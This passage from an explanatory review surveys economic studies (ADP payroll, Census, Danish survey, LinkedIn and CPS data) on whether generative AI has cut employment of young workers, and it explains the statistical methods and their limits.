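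In the second story, AI harms young workers through their education. Colleges teach written, standardised knowledge, which language models handle well. If employers need fewer people with such knowledge, jobs that require degrees will lose young workers because of AI, and holding degrees constant will remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The 17.9 figure would then be closer to the true effect.

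Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range because exposure and education overlap too heavily in these data to choose between them. In the least exposed quintile, no occupation has a workforce that is more than 35 percent graduates.

In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, so a slump among graduates cannot fully explain the decline. In occupations where more than 70 percent have a degree, employment fell generally, with little difference between more and less exposed jobs. This second result counts against AI as the main cause, because employment among graduates should then also have fallen most in the jobs language models can do best.

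### The hiring boom and what came before ChatGPT

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. From 2022, American tax law also made firms deduct software development costs, including developers' salaries, over several years, which made programmers more expensive just as postings for them dropped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations by leaving out computer occupations, and then technology firms. The gap hardly changed without the occupations and was slightly smaller without the firms, so the pattern is not limited to programmers.

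The longer panel suggests, though, that the boom and correction extended beyond technology. Relative to the least exposed quintile, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It was back at its starting level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points below it.

By this arithmetic, the gap moved by about 5.4 points a year in the two and a half years before ChatGPT and about 4.7 points a year afterwards, so the decline did not speed up when generative AI arrived. An analyst who extended the earlier trend, as with the programmers in the invented country, would find no additional decline to attribute to AI.

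The researchers argue that if the decline in exposed jobs had only reversed the pandemic's extra hiring, it should have ended in late 2022, when those jobs returned to their former level. Instead, it continued for more than three years. This argument depends on 2018 and 2019 being the right baseline. The researchers concede that a slow change in the market for young workers, such as remote work or the damage to schooling, would also make the decline continue past that point.

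Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each of 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits. In the most exposed groups, the risk began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT came out. They found a large effect with a regression that starts the AI era in November 2022, but it disappeared when they allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The terms for AI exposure after the launch then added less than 0.001 to the share of variation the model explains.

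The interest rate rose steeply from March 2022 and stayed well above its earlier level, so in a regression it acts much like a variable marking whether a date falls before or after spring 2022. Its estimated effect would therefore include the effects of other causes that began at about that time, such as the tax change or the end of the hiring boom.

Frank and colleagues acknowledge that benefit claims also miss most people who have never had a job, since they usually cannot claim. If AI mainly keeps firms from hiring beginners, as the ADP records suggest, its effect could grow without a rise in claims.

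For that reason the team also followed graduates through about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Months before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already taking a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage. They were also taking a smaller share of well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a wider problem for graduates. The data on job starts end in December 2024, so they don't cover the later widening of the ADP gap. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed material found their first jobs slightly sooner, though students choose their own courses and the differences are small.

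Frank and colleagues argue persuasively that ChatGPT's launch date is a poor dividing line, but their case that the lack of a break at that date counts against AI is weaker. They note that AI models have improved continuously and that companies took time to adopt them. If so, AI would produce a gradually widening gap, which is the pattern in the ADP records.

### The Census records

Payroll data from one company don't show whether the pattern exists nationally. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the US Census Bureau compiles from employers' administrative records on most private jobs. These data include workers' age and industry but not their occupation, so Tucker compared industries within each state by how exposed their typical staff are to AI.

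Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these industry-and-state groups fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in the less exposed groups. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring, as in the ADP records. The association appears in most sectors, though a few dominate the most exposed fifth. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because it was calculated from a smaller young workforce.

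Tucker estimated how employment, hiring and departures in each industry respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy, whereas the other studies looked at which industries had been sensitive to rates in the past. Tucker then calculated that the unexpected changes up to 2023 would have produced up to one quarter of the recent decline, or at most 3 percentage points of a 12 percent fall. This effect does not explain how suddenly hiring dropped in the exposed industries.

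The remaining 9 points include the effects of remote work, education and anything else that changed for young people in exposed industries, so they are not an estimate of AI's effect. Tucker also found signs that some trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic.

The speed of the drop is also hard to interpret. Compared with older workers in the same industries, hiring of young workers to replace people who left fell abruptly when ChatGPT was released. The timing seems to point to AI, but Iscenko and Curto Millet find it implausible that companies reacted so soon to a product they had barely seen. It also doesn't match the within-firm ADP estimates, which begin to fall only in 2024.

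Subtracting the shares assigned to other causes would not isolate AI's share either, because each is a share of a different total. Researchers attribute 64 percent of the rise in graduates' unemployment since 2017–19 to remote work, and up to 25 percent of the fall in young employment in Tucker's exposed industries to monetary policy. Controlling for education removes about 50 percent of the ADP gap.

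### Two earlier downturns

Meng and Chen asked whether the pattern is new. They sorted industries in the same Census data by today's AI exposure and looked at the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and the years just after them, before generative AI existed.

Their measure is a triple difference. A difference-in-differences would compare young workers in exposed industries with young workers elsewhere. The weakness is that exposed industries may be doing badly for reasons that affect everyone in them, such as a slump in software. So Meng and Chen calculated the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44 and subtracted it. In symbols, with Δ for the change in the logarithm of employment, the triple difference is

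(Δ young exposed − Δ young other) − (Δ older exposed − Δ older other).

Here are their figures for the 21 states with data for all three periods.

| Change in log employment | 2001 and after | 2008–09 and after | Recent, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | 0.062 | −0.090 | 0.082 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | 0.023 |
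| Ages 35–44, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | 0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

In the recent period, young workers in exposed industries did worse than other young workers, with a gap of −0.143 − 0.082 = −0.225. The same gap for older workers was 0.023 − 0.069, or about −0.047 from unrounded figures. The difference between the two gaps is −0.178, which means that young employment in exposed industries is about 16 percent lower than it would be if young workers had done no worse there, relative to older workers, than in other industries.

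The three results are practically the same size, given standard errors of about 0.04 to 0.05. White-collar industries that score high on AI exposure shed young workers about as strongly after the dot-com crash and the financial crisis as they have since ChatGPT's release.

The ageing effect that Iscenko and Curto Millet described could produce this without AI. If exposed industries freeze hiring in a downturn, the group aged 22 to 24 shrinks because nobody replaces those who turn 25, while workers turning 35 still join the group aged 35 to 44. The triple difference removes shocks that affect all ages in an industry equally. A general hiring freeze affects the measured age groups unequally, so its effect remains in the estimate and looks like harm specific to young workers.

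In 2001 and 2008–09, however, exposed industries lost older workers too. This time older workers' employment there rose slightly, though the rise is too small to distinguish from zero. The recent result is also out of line with ordinary times. In 30 overlapping three-year windows outside the 2007–09 recession, nearly all triple differences lay between −0.084 and 0.083. The recent pattern therefore looks like a recession for young workers in exposed industries but not for their older colleagues.

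Meng and Chen also shuffled the labels "exposed" and "other" among industries at random, 999 times, to see how often chance would produce a gap as large as the real one. It almost never did when they shuffled across the whole economy (p = 0.002), but it did about one time in eight when they shuffled only within broad sectors (p = 0.121). The gap may therefore reflect something about whole sectors, such as finance and information, where exposed industries are concentrated. Meng and Chen designed these comparisons after seeing their main results and call them exploratory.

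The household survey figures are weaker. The triple difference was −0.127 from July 2025 to September 2026, but only because employment grew everywhere else. Young employment in exposed occupations had not fallen. With equal weight on every combination of occupation and state, the triple difference shrank to −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A similar pattern in earlier downturns does not rule out AI as a cause this time. A hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group of workers whether managers stopped hiring because borrowing was expensive or because software had taken over beginners' tasks. AI may also have added to the downturn's effect by letting firms that wanted to cut costs leave junior posts empty for longer.

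But the precedent makes the pattern weaker evidence for AI. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on whether AI or an ordinary hiring slump caused the decline, and AI would produce such a gap 90% of the time. If a slump would produce it only 5% of the time, seeing the gap moves the odds to 18 to 1 in favour of AI. If a slump would produce it 60% of the time, which is possible given that the gap appeared in both the 2001 and 2008 recessions, the odds move only to 3 to 2. These numbers are invented, but the two recessions are a reason to raise the estimated probability that a slump would produce the gap.

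Meng and Chen conclude that to separate the two causes, researchers would need records of employers' decisions to recruit or replace people, linked to whether those employers were already using AI. Researchers cannot make this link with the ADP panel because ADP anonymizes its firms before researchers see them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead, which was the nearest substitute they could find. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in the states where people use it least. High-use and low-use states also differ in many other ways, including how many technology companies they have.

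## Denmark and the firms that adopted AI

Danish records let researchers see which workplaces encourage staff to use chatbots and follow the people on those payrolls month by month. Unlike exposure scores, these records let them compare hiring at employers that adopted AI with hiring at employers that didn't.

A single exposure score per occupation also stays fixed while the tasks in its jobs change. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, rated the tasks in 9.4 million American job adverts. From the third quarter of 2023, about 39 percent of the fall in average exposure came from employers rewriting the tasks of comparable jobs.

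### A survey of 7,000 Danish workplaces

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers through Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, which can write to every Dane's digital mailbox. In late 2023 and again in late 2024 they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists, office clerks and teachers. They picked workplaces at random and, at all but the largest, invited everyone in the relevant job. In 2024 about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the survey, and the economists matched nearly all of them to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation.

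Only about one in five of those invited gave complete answers, and keen chatbot users may have been more likely to reply. To check for this, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Bigger prizes raised the response rate from 20 to 23 percent, but reported chatbot use changed by no more than two percentage points.

A workplace counts as an adopter if its staff say their employer encourages them to use chatbots. About 43 percent of workers said so, while 6 percent said their employer banned chatbots. Where employers did nothing, 41 percent of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use but did nothing else, the figures were 76 and 18 percent.

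The design is a difference-in-differences around ChatGPT's release in November 2022, comparing people or workplaces within the same occupation. In 2024, workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, but they had already earned about that much more before ChatGPT existed. Once the economists subtracted the earlier gap, no difference remained, so the 2024 comparison alone would have wrongly suggested that AI raised earnings. Their 95 percent confidence intervals, the range of effects compatible with the data, exclude a change in earnings of more than 3 percent in the month-by-month estimates and more than 2 percent in the yearly averages.

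*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported similarly small effects. An Ars Technica article quoted by FlowingData (2025) put the limit on those effects at 1 percent, so the margin has since widened.

The 2 percent limit on earnings effects is less dramatic than it sounds, because users reported saving about 3 percent of their working hours on average. Even if employers had turned all of that time into pay, earnings would have risen by only about 3 percent. The yearly averages also allow chatbot users a separate time trend, which can absorb an effect that builds up slowly. This seems to have happened with job changes. By December 2024, users were working about 4 percent of a full-time job more in their latest occupation than non-users, a sign that more of them had switched. The averaged estimate is 1.3 percent, and Humlum and Vestergaard attribute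 the difference to the trend.

### Young workers in Denmark

A decline in young workers' employment like the one in the United States also appears in Denmark. The number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed fell in software, law, marketing and several other exposed occupations. Across the 11 occupations, their share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8 percent.

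But the share fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The confidence interval excludes a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. Total hours there diverged by no more than 2 percent, and hiring and departures stayed in line with those at other workplaces.

Humlum and Vestergaard use the interval to calculate an upper bound on AI's contribution to the decline. If every workplace that encouraged AI use had suffered the largest loss the interval allows, the national share would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points, a little under a quarter of the actual decline. This calculation assumes that AI did not affect hiring at other workplaces.

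### American firms that advertised for AI staff

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, reached a very different result for the United States. They used LinkedIn profiles and 199 million job adverts from about 281,000 firms. A keyword search found 603,000 adverts that mentioned generative AI, and a language model picked out 132,000 of these that sought someone to build it into the firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted one of these "integrator" adverts by March 2025. The 10,433 adopters made up 3.7 percent of the firms but had 16 percent of the jobs.

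From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at firms that later adopted AI moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms. It began to fall in early 2023, and six quarters later it was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. Most of the junior decline came from slower hiring, as in the payroll records.

Hosseini and Lichtinger then compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which cancels out anything that affects the whole firm equally, and again found a fall of about 9 percent. This is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it appears, because a general hiring freeze also shrinks junior ranks faster than senior ones, much as Iscenko and Curto Millet showed for age groups.

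The paper's best evidence comes from aligning firms by the date of their first job advert for an AI integrator. Junior employment at these firms, relative to other firms, was flat for the eight quarters before the advert, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 percent lower eight quarters after it. An economy-wide shock would have to hit each firm just after it advertised to produce that pattern.

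### Firms choose to adopt

Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, which can bias estimates of AI's effect on jobs in either direction. If thriving firms adopt AI, their growth hides the jobs it removed. If firms that over-hired during the pandemic adopt it, their later job cuts look like an effect of AI.

Selection looks mild in the Danish data, at least on traits researchers can measure. A firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement to use AI within an occupation. American adopters differ far more from other firms, averaging 546 employees against 108. More than half are in information or professional services, and 47 percent of their juniors work in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 22 percent at other firms.

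Hosseini and Lichtinger allow junior and senior employment to change differently over time in each broad sector. But the American classification puts software consultancies in the same broad sector as law firms and vets, so a slump confined to software would still look like an effect of adoption. Highly exposed junior jobs at adopters also grew by about 14 percent between 2018 and late 2022, relative to less exposed junior jobs and to the same comparison at other firms, then lost half of that gain by early 2025. Part of the decline could be a hiring boom reversing, as among the firms that later bought Copilot in Raymond and Dillon's data.

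A study's choice of firms can also create a spurious effect. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. It sorts firms that paid freelance sites such as Upwork in early 2022 by the share of their spending that went to those sites. By late 2025, the heaviest users had cut that share by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest and raised their share of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that they replaced each dollar of freelance work with three cents of AI spending.

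But some of those firms were heavy users only because they had a big freelance project that spring. Their spending would have dropped anyway, yet the three-cent figure includes the whole fall as an effect of AI. Stevens notes a possible pre-trend among the heaviest users.

### An instrument built from hiring networks

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for selection with an instrumental variable. Their data run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly cover machine learning from before chatbots. They used online CVs to count each firm's employees who build AI applications and to identify what those applications do.

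The instrument relies on firms tending to recruit from the same few employers. Suppose the insurer United Health often hires people from the retailer Target. If Target builds up a large AI staff, some of them will end up at United Health, even if United Health has no special reason to want AI. Hampole and colleagues predict a firm's AI staff from the growth of AI staff at the firms it usually hires from. They leave AI specialists out when they map who hires from whom, because otherwise a firm's demand for AI would affect its own instrument.

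The instrument is valid only if AI growth at Target affects employment at United Health solely by bringing it AI staff. This condition fails if firms that hire from each other also share markets or cities, because a regional boom could then raise AI hiring at one and ordinary hiring at the other. It also fails if Target's AI makes its analysts redundant and United Health hires them, because the instrument then changes the supply of ordinary workers as well as AI specialists.

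With the instrument, an occupation whose tasks were one standard deviation more exposed to its employer's AI lost about 14 percent of its share of the firm's jobs. The estimate without the instrument was smaller, possibly because selection hid part of the effect. But the instrument could also have enlarged the estimate by affecting jobs through one of those other routes. The net effect on employment was muted because firms that used AI grew. Hampole and colleagues estimate that food preparation's share of all jobs fell, even though AI does few of its tasks, because its employers rarely use AI and so grew more slowly.

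Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by studying an event that firms had no say in, such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023.

### When the comparison group uses AI too

None of these researchers observes AI use directly and completely, and each method puts some users in the wrong group.

| Researchers | How they observe AI use | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Staff report that the employer encourages chatbots | Workers who use chatbots unprompted |
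| Hosseini and Lichtinger | The firm advertises for someone to integrate generative AI | Firms that use it without advertising such a job |
| Hampole and colleagues | Employees' CVs describe AI work | Firms that use ready-made tools |
| Stevens | The firm pays OpenAI or Anthropic | Free accounts, and tools from Google and Microsoft |

Hidden use in the comparison group generally pushes an estimate toward zero, and in Denmark the problem is large. Suppose AI's effect on a workplace grows in proportion to the share of its staff who use it. The measured gap between the two kinds of workplace is then

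measured gap = (share using AI where encouraged − share using it elsewhere) × effect if everyone used it.

The shares of workers who have ever used a chatbot differ by about 0.76 − 0.41 = 0.35. A measured gap of up to 2 percent in total hours could therefore reflect an effect of up to 2 / 0.35, or about 6 percent, at a workplace where everyone has used one. If only daily use matters, the difference is 0.18 − 0.07 = 0.11 and the limit rises to about 18 percent. The Danish estimate is therefore much less precise for the effect of AI use than for the effect of encouragement.

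Humlum and Vestergaard partly answer this by looking at workplaces that encouraged AI use, trained staff and provided a company chatbot. In these workplaces, 28 percent of staff used AI daily, and the study found no detectable effect on employment there either. This comparison is stronger, but it is still far from comparing a workplace that uses AI throughout with one that doesn't.

Their sample includes only people who held one of the 11 jobs in June 2024, so it also misses any workplace that had already shed all its staff in those jobs.

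In the American study, Hosseini and Lichtinger argue that their strict definition of adoption makes the 9 percent an underestimate, because firms that use AI quietly are counted as non-adopters. That is true if misclassification is the only problem, but a strict definition does not remove a false effect caused by selection.

### Cutting back before using the tools

Employers might also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon. Turning away applicants costs less than dismissing staff later, so a firm could reasonably stop hiring them before it used any AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest this as an explanation for why junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release. They note that mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023.

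Some such explanation is needed because most firms in the "adopter" line had not yet adopted AI, as measured by a first integrator advert, when the line began to fall. Only about 30 firms a month posted a first advert before 2023, so roughly 500 of the eventual 10,433 adopters had done so by the end of 2022.

Yet the analysis by advert date shows no decline in junior hiring before the advert, although one should appear if firms had made cuts well ahead of adoption. Some firms may have been using AI before they advertised, or something else may have affected this type of firm in early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger say their data cannot test the anticipation theory directly.

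Anticipation would also distort the Danish comparison. If employers everywhere held back on junior posts because of what they had read about ChatGPT, workplaces that encouraged AI use and those that didn't would have cut back equally, and the comparison would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that anticipatory hiring freezes are one possible cause of the national decline in employment among young workers. They found that the firms using AI did not drive this decline, but AI could still have caused some of it through employers' expectations. If employers expected more than the tools could do, the lost hiring might later return.

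### Effects on firms that did not adopt

Spillovers could also distort the comparison between adopters and other firms. For example, an adopter that expands by poaching competitors' staff appears to create jobs when it has only moved them.

Humlum and Vestergaard looked in several ways for effects beyond the firms that adopted AI. The 11 occupations they studied accounted for a steady 20 percent of Danish hours and earnings before and after ChatGPT, but that figure covers all ages and could hide a small loss among the youngest workers. They also built a model of the market in which adopters affect other firms only by changing their own output, employment or pay. Since adopters' pay and employment hadn't changed, the model implies almost no effect on anyone else. The model leaves out firms that cut hiring only because of what they expect AI to do.

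In the survey, 99.5 percent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. But they all had jobs, so the survey left out people whom employers had decided not to hire.

The American result accounts for less of the national decline than its size suggests. Adopters hold 16 percent of the jobs in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample but, by a rough calculation from the paper's averages, only about an eighth of the junior jobs. A 9 percent cut in junior jobs at these firms therefore removes about 1 percent of all junior jobs in the sample. Even if every lost job had been in a highly exposed occupation, the loss would be around 4 percent of the junior jobs in those occupations. In the ADP payroll panel, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 11 percent. Other causes would account for most of a fall that large, unless firms that use AI without being counted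 as adopters also cut junior jobs, or firms cut them in anticipation of AI.

### Does Denmark carry over?

Chandar suggests that the Danish and American results may differ because of institutions, the measures of adoption or the statistical methods. Institutions are the least convincing explanation for hiring, because Danish firms can hire and dismiss workers easily, much as American firms can. Collective agreements cover 81 percent of Danish workers, but in most of the occupations studied, firms and their staff largely settle pay between themselves. Teachers are the main exception, with central agreements setting pay for about 96 percent of those covered. The absence of a pay rise for teachers is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect on pay, and its absence for Danish software developers is more informative.

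Evidence from Sweden also casts doubt on the institutional explanation. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, Lodefalk and co-authors (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers. The study measures exposure to AI rather than adoption, so it can't show that employers' use of AI caused the fall, but it suggests that a Nordic labour market does not protect young workers from the decline.

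Nearly half of the Danish respondents were teachers or office clerks, and only about a tenth were software developers. Estimates for single occupations have wide confidence intervals, so a loss confined to young programmers could go unnoticed.

The Danish records stop in December 2024, so Humlum and Vestergaard observed only about one year of the post-2023 period still in dispute in the United States. Their model also assumes that AI produces something only when a worker prompts it, which leaves out software that completes a task on its own.

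## What national unemployment data can and cannot detect

American employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026 and the unemployment rate was 4.2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). If AI has put people out of work, the rate counts some of them but doesn't separate them from other unemployed people. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that natural disasters, economic disruptions and the seasons also move the rate, which makes it hard to attribute a change to anything as diffuse as AI adoption.

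Economists therefore split the rate by occupation and check whether unemployment rose more in jobs where AI can do more of the work. They can do this with the Current Population Survey (CPS) because its interviewers ask unemployed people what their last job was. The data are public and cover the whole country, so the results don't depend on which firms use a particular payroll company. Yet economists who used the survey in 2026 came to different conclusions.

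### Four readings of the same survey

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of jobs Americans hold. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the lab's researchers reasoned that if chatbots were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs at greatest risk. They found that the labour market was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

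In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (March 2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30 percent who have no exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education. They looked at June, July and August, when unemployment in this group runs nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Their unemployment rate did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers or relative to other groups.

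Two months later, Kaymak (2026) found the opposite in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. They were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs any faster.

| Study | Outcome | Whom it covers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
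| Yale Budget Lab | Occupations' shares of employment | All ages | Other occupations | No clear link with AI |
| Anthropic | Unemployment rate | All ages, by last job | Workers with no exposure | Small, insignificant rise |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment rate, official and widened | Graduates aged 22–25 | Earlier summers, older graduates, young non-graduates | No significant rise |
| Kaymak | Unemployment, job loss and job finding | Workers by occupation, with a focus on the young | Less exposed occupations | Larger rise in exposed jobs |

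### Losing a job, finding one, and never having had one

If a share *s* of workers lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at about s / (s + f). If 1 percent of workers lose a job and 25 percent of the unemployed find one, the rate is 0.01 / 0.26, or 3.8 percent. If *f* then drops to 22 percent, the rate rises to 4.3 percent with no rise in job losses.

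In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo also found the pattern Kaymak describes. They combined the CPS with job adverts to identify workers in exposed occupations whose industries often advertise for AI skills. These workers' unemployment is low, but it has risen more than other groups' since language models arrived, because their chances of finding a job fell further. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that this has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains when the economy is neither booming nor slumping, by about 0.2 percentage points.

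An unemployment rate is a poor measure of what happens to people starting their careers. People generally count as unemployed only if they have actively looked for work in the past four weeks. Those who have never had a job also have no last occupation, so researchers cannot classify them as exposed or unexposed to AI. A Dallas Fed analysis found that employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the workforce, and less because of layoffs or slow job finding among the unemployed.

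Anthropic's results show how much the choice of outcome matters. Massenkoff and McCrory found that unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat. But in the same survey, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in those occupations had fallen by 14 percent on average since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2022. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. The fall is only just statistically significant, and people misreport job changes in surveys. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones or gone back to college.

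Fairlie and Wu tried to close this gap by also counting graduates who want a job but are not looking for one, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them adds nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate of recent graduates, but this wider rate did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 either.

The Yale comparison covers workers of all ages, which dilutes any loss confined to the young. If people aged 22 to 25 held 8 percent of the jobs in an occupation, as they did in the Danish occupations, then a 19 percent loss among them, matching the gap in the ADP payroll records, would shrink the occupation by only 1.5 percent. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, ran their own version of the Yale comparison on CPS data. Employment in exposed occupations grew 1.3 percent more than elsewhere between early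 2022 and early 2026, but the 95 percent interval runs from 5.0 percent less to 7.6 percent more, which easily includes a loss of 1.5 percent.

Narrowing the comparison to young workers raises a different problem. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that the CPS sample is much smaller than ADP's, which limits how finely researchers can divide it by age and AI exposure at once.

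### Compared with whom, and since when

*AI and Jobs* (2025), from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, found that people in jobs exposed to AI are better paid, better educated and less likely to be unemployed than people in other jobs. In Anthropic's data, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more than the unexposed group, and 17.4 percent of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. When the pandemic arrived, unemployment rose far more among the unexposed, who are more likely to work in person.

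Ahn and Carollo say that the jobs of workers less exposed to AI usually depend more on the business cycle. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. SIEPR's researchers take this as a sign of a generally softening labour market. But if a softening market normally hurts the least exposed more, it doesn't fully explain the similar rise among the most exposed. For example, if unemployment usually rose 1.5 times as much in the least exposed group (an invented ratio), a rise of 0.85 points there would go with a rise of about 0.57 points in the most exposed group, leaving 0.2 of the observed 0.77 points unexplained. That remainder could come from AI, remote work or anything else that affects office jobs.

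The choice of exposure score probably isn't the main reason some of these studies find no effect. EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front* runs its analysis with five scores from four research papers, and the Brookings review reports that the broad conclusion held for all five, with small differences. But those results date from 2025, and most of the disagreement is about 2026.

Fairlie and Wu used older graduates and young people without degrees as their comparison groups. Both choices are sensible, but either could hide an effect. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young graduates and for young workers without degrees, and treats this as a sign that AI is probably not driving the rise. But AI could produce the same pattern if graduates who can't get office jobs because of it take shop jobs that other young people would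 have had.

Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years because nobody agrees on when AI use became widespread, and because the pandemic distorts earlier baselines. If AI had already hurt graduates in 2024 and 2025, the baseline includes some of that harm, which makes AI's effect in 2026 harder to detect. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, a Dallas Fed article from the same month as Fairlie and Wu's paper, Smith (2026) concluded that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it performs more efficiently than people do. Both can be right if most of the damage came before 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work, as Emanuel and her co-authors would predict.

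An average over many months can also hide a recent change. If AI had no effect on unemployment for two years and then raised it by 0.6 points in the third, the average effect over the three years would be 0.2 points. Anthropic's figure is an average over the whole period since November 2022.

Even the studies that find a gap do not identify AI as the main cause of the national rise in unemployment. *Aggregate or Structural?*, a Richmond Fed brief by Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), found that job finding fell most among workers with stable careers in highly exposed occupations. But that group is too small to drive the national figure, and less exposed workers account for about half of the fall in job finding since mid-2023. Long searches are common outside exposed work too. The share of job seekers unemployed for six months or longer is above its pre-pandemic level in most age and education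 groups, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026).

### The smallest effect the survey would show

A study can fail to find an effect because there is none or because the data are too noisy to show it. The minimum detectable effect helps distinguish the two. The standard error measures how widely estimates scatter around the true value, and researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of such studies would miss significance by chance. For 80 percent of them to reach it, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable effect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

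Meng and Chen repeated Anthropic's comparison on CPS data from November 2022 to January 2026. They found that unemployment in the exposed group had risen by 0.0021, or 0.21 percentage points, relative to the unexposed group, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0015 to 0.0058. Such an interval is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors wide, so

standard error = (0.0058 + 0.0015) / 3.92 ≈ 0.0019

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × 0.0019 ≈ 0.0052.

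That is about half a percentage point. If AI had raised unemployment in exposed jobs by 0.21 points, a comparison this precise would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it. Because an estimate must reach about 0.37 points to be statistically significant, any study that detected the effect would have overstated it by at least three quarters.

The difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers also changed before ChatGPT existed. When Meng and Chen ran the same comparison on November 2015 to January 2019, exposed workers' unemployment rose by 0.31 percentage points relative to the unexposed group. That is more than the rise since ChatGPT's release, though its interval also includes zero. A relative rise of 0.2 or 0.3 points would therefore be weak evidence of an AI effect, even if a larger sample made it statistically significant.

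Anthropic's economists expect their own analysis to detect a difference of around one percentage point, a ballpark estimate that they say will change as data accumulate. Two of their scenarios are far above that threshold. In one, every worker in the most exposed tenth of the workforce is laid off. Unemployment in the most exposed quarter would then rise from 3 to 43 percent, since a tenth of all workers is 40 percent of a quarter of them, and national unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent. In the other, a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" doubles the exposed group's rate from 3 to 6 percent.

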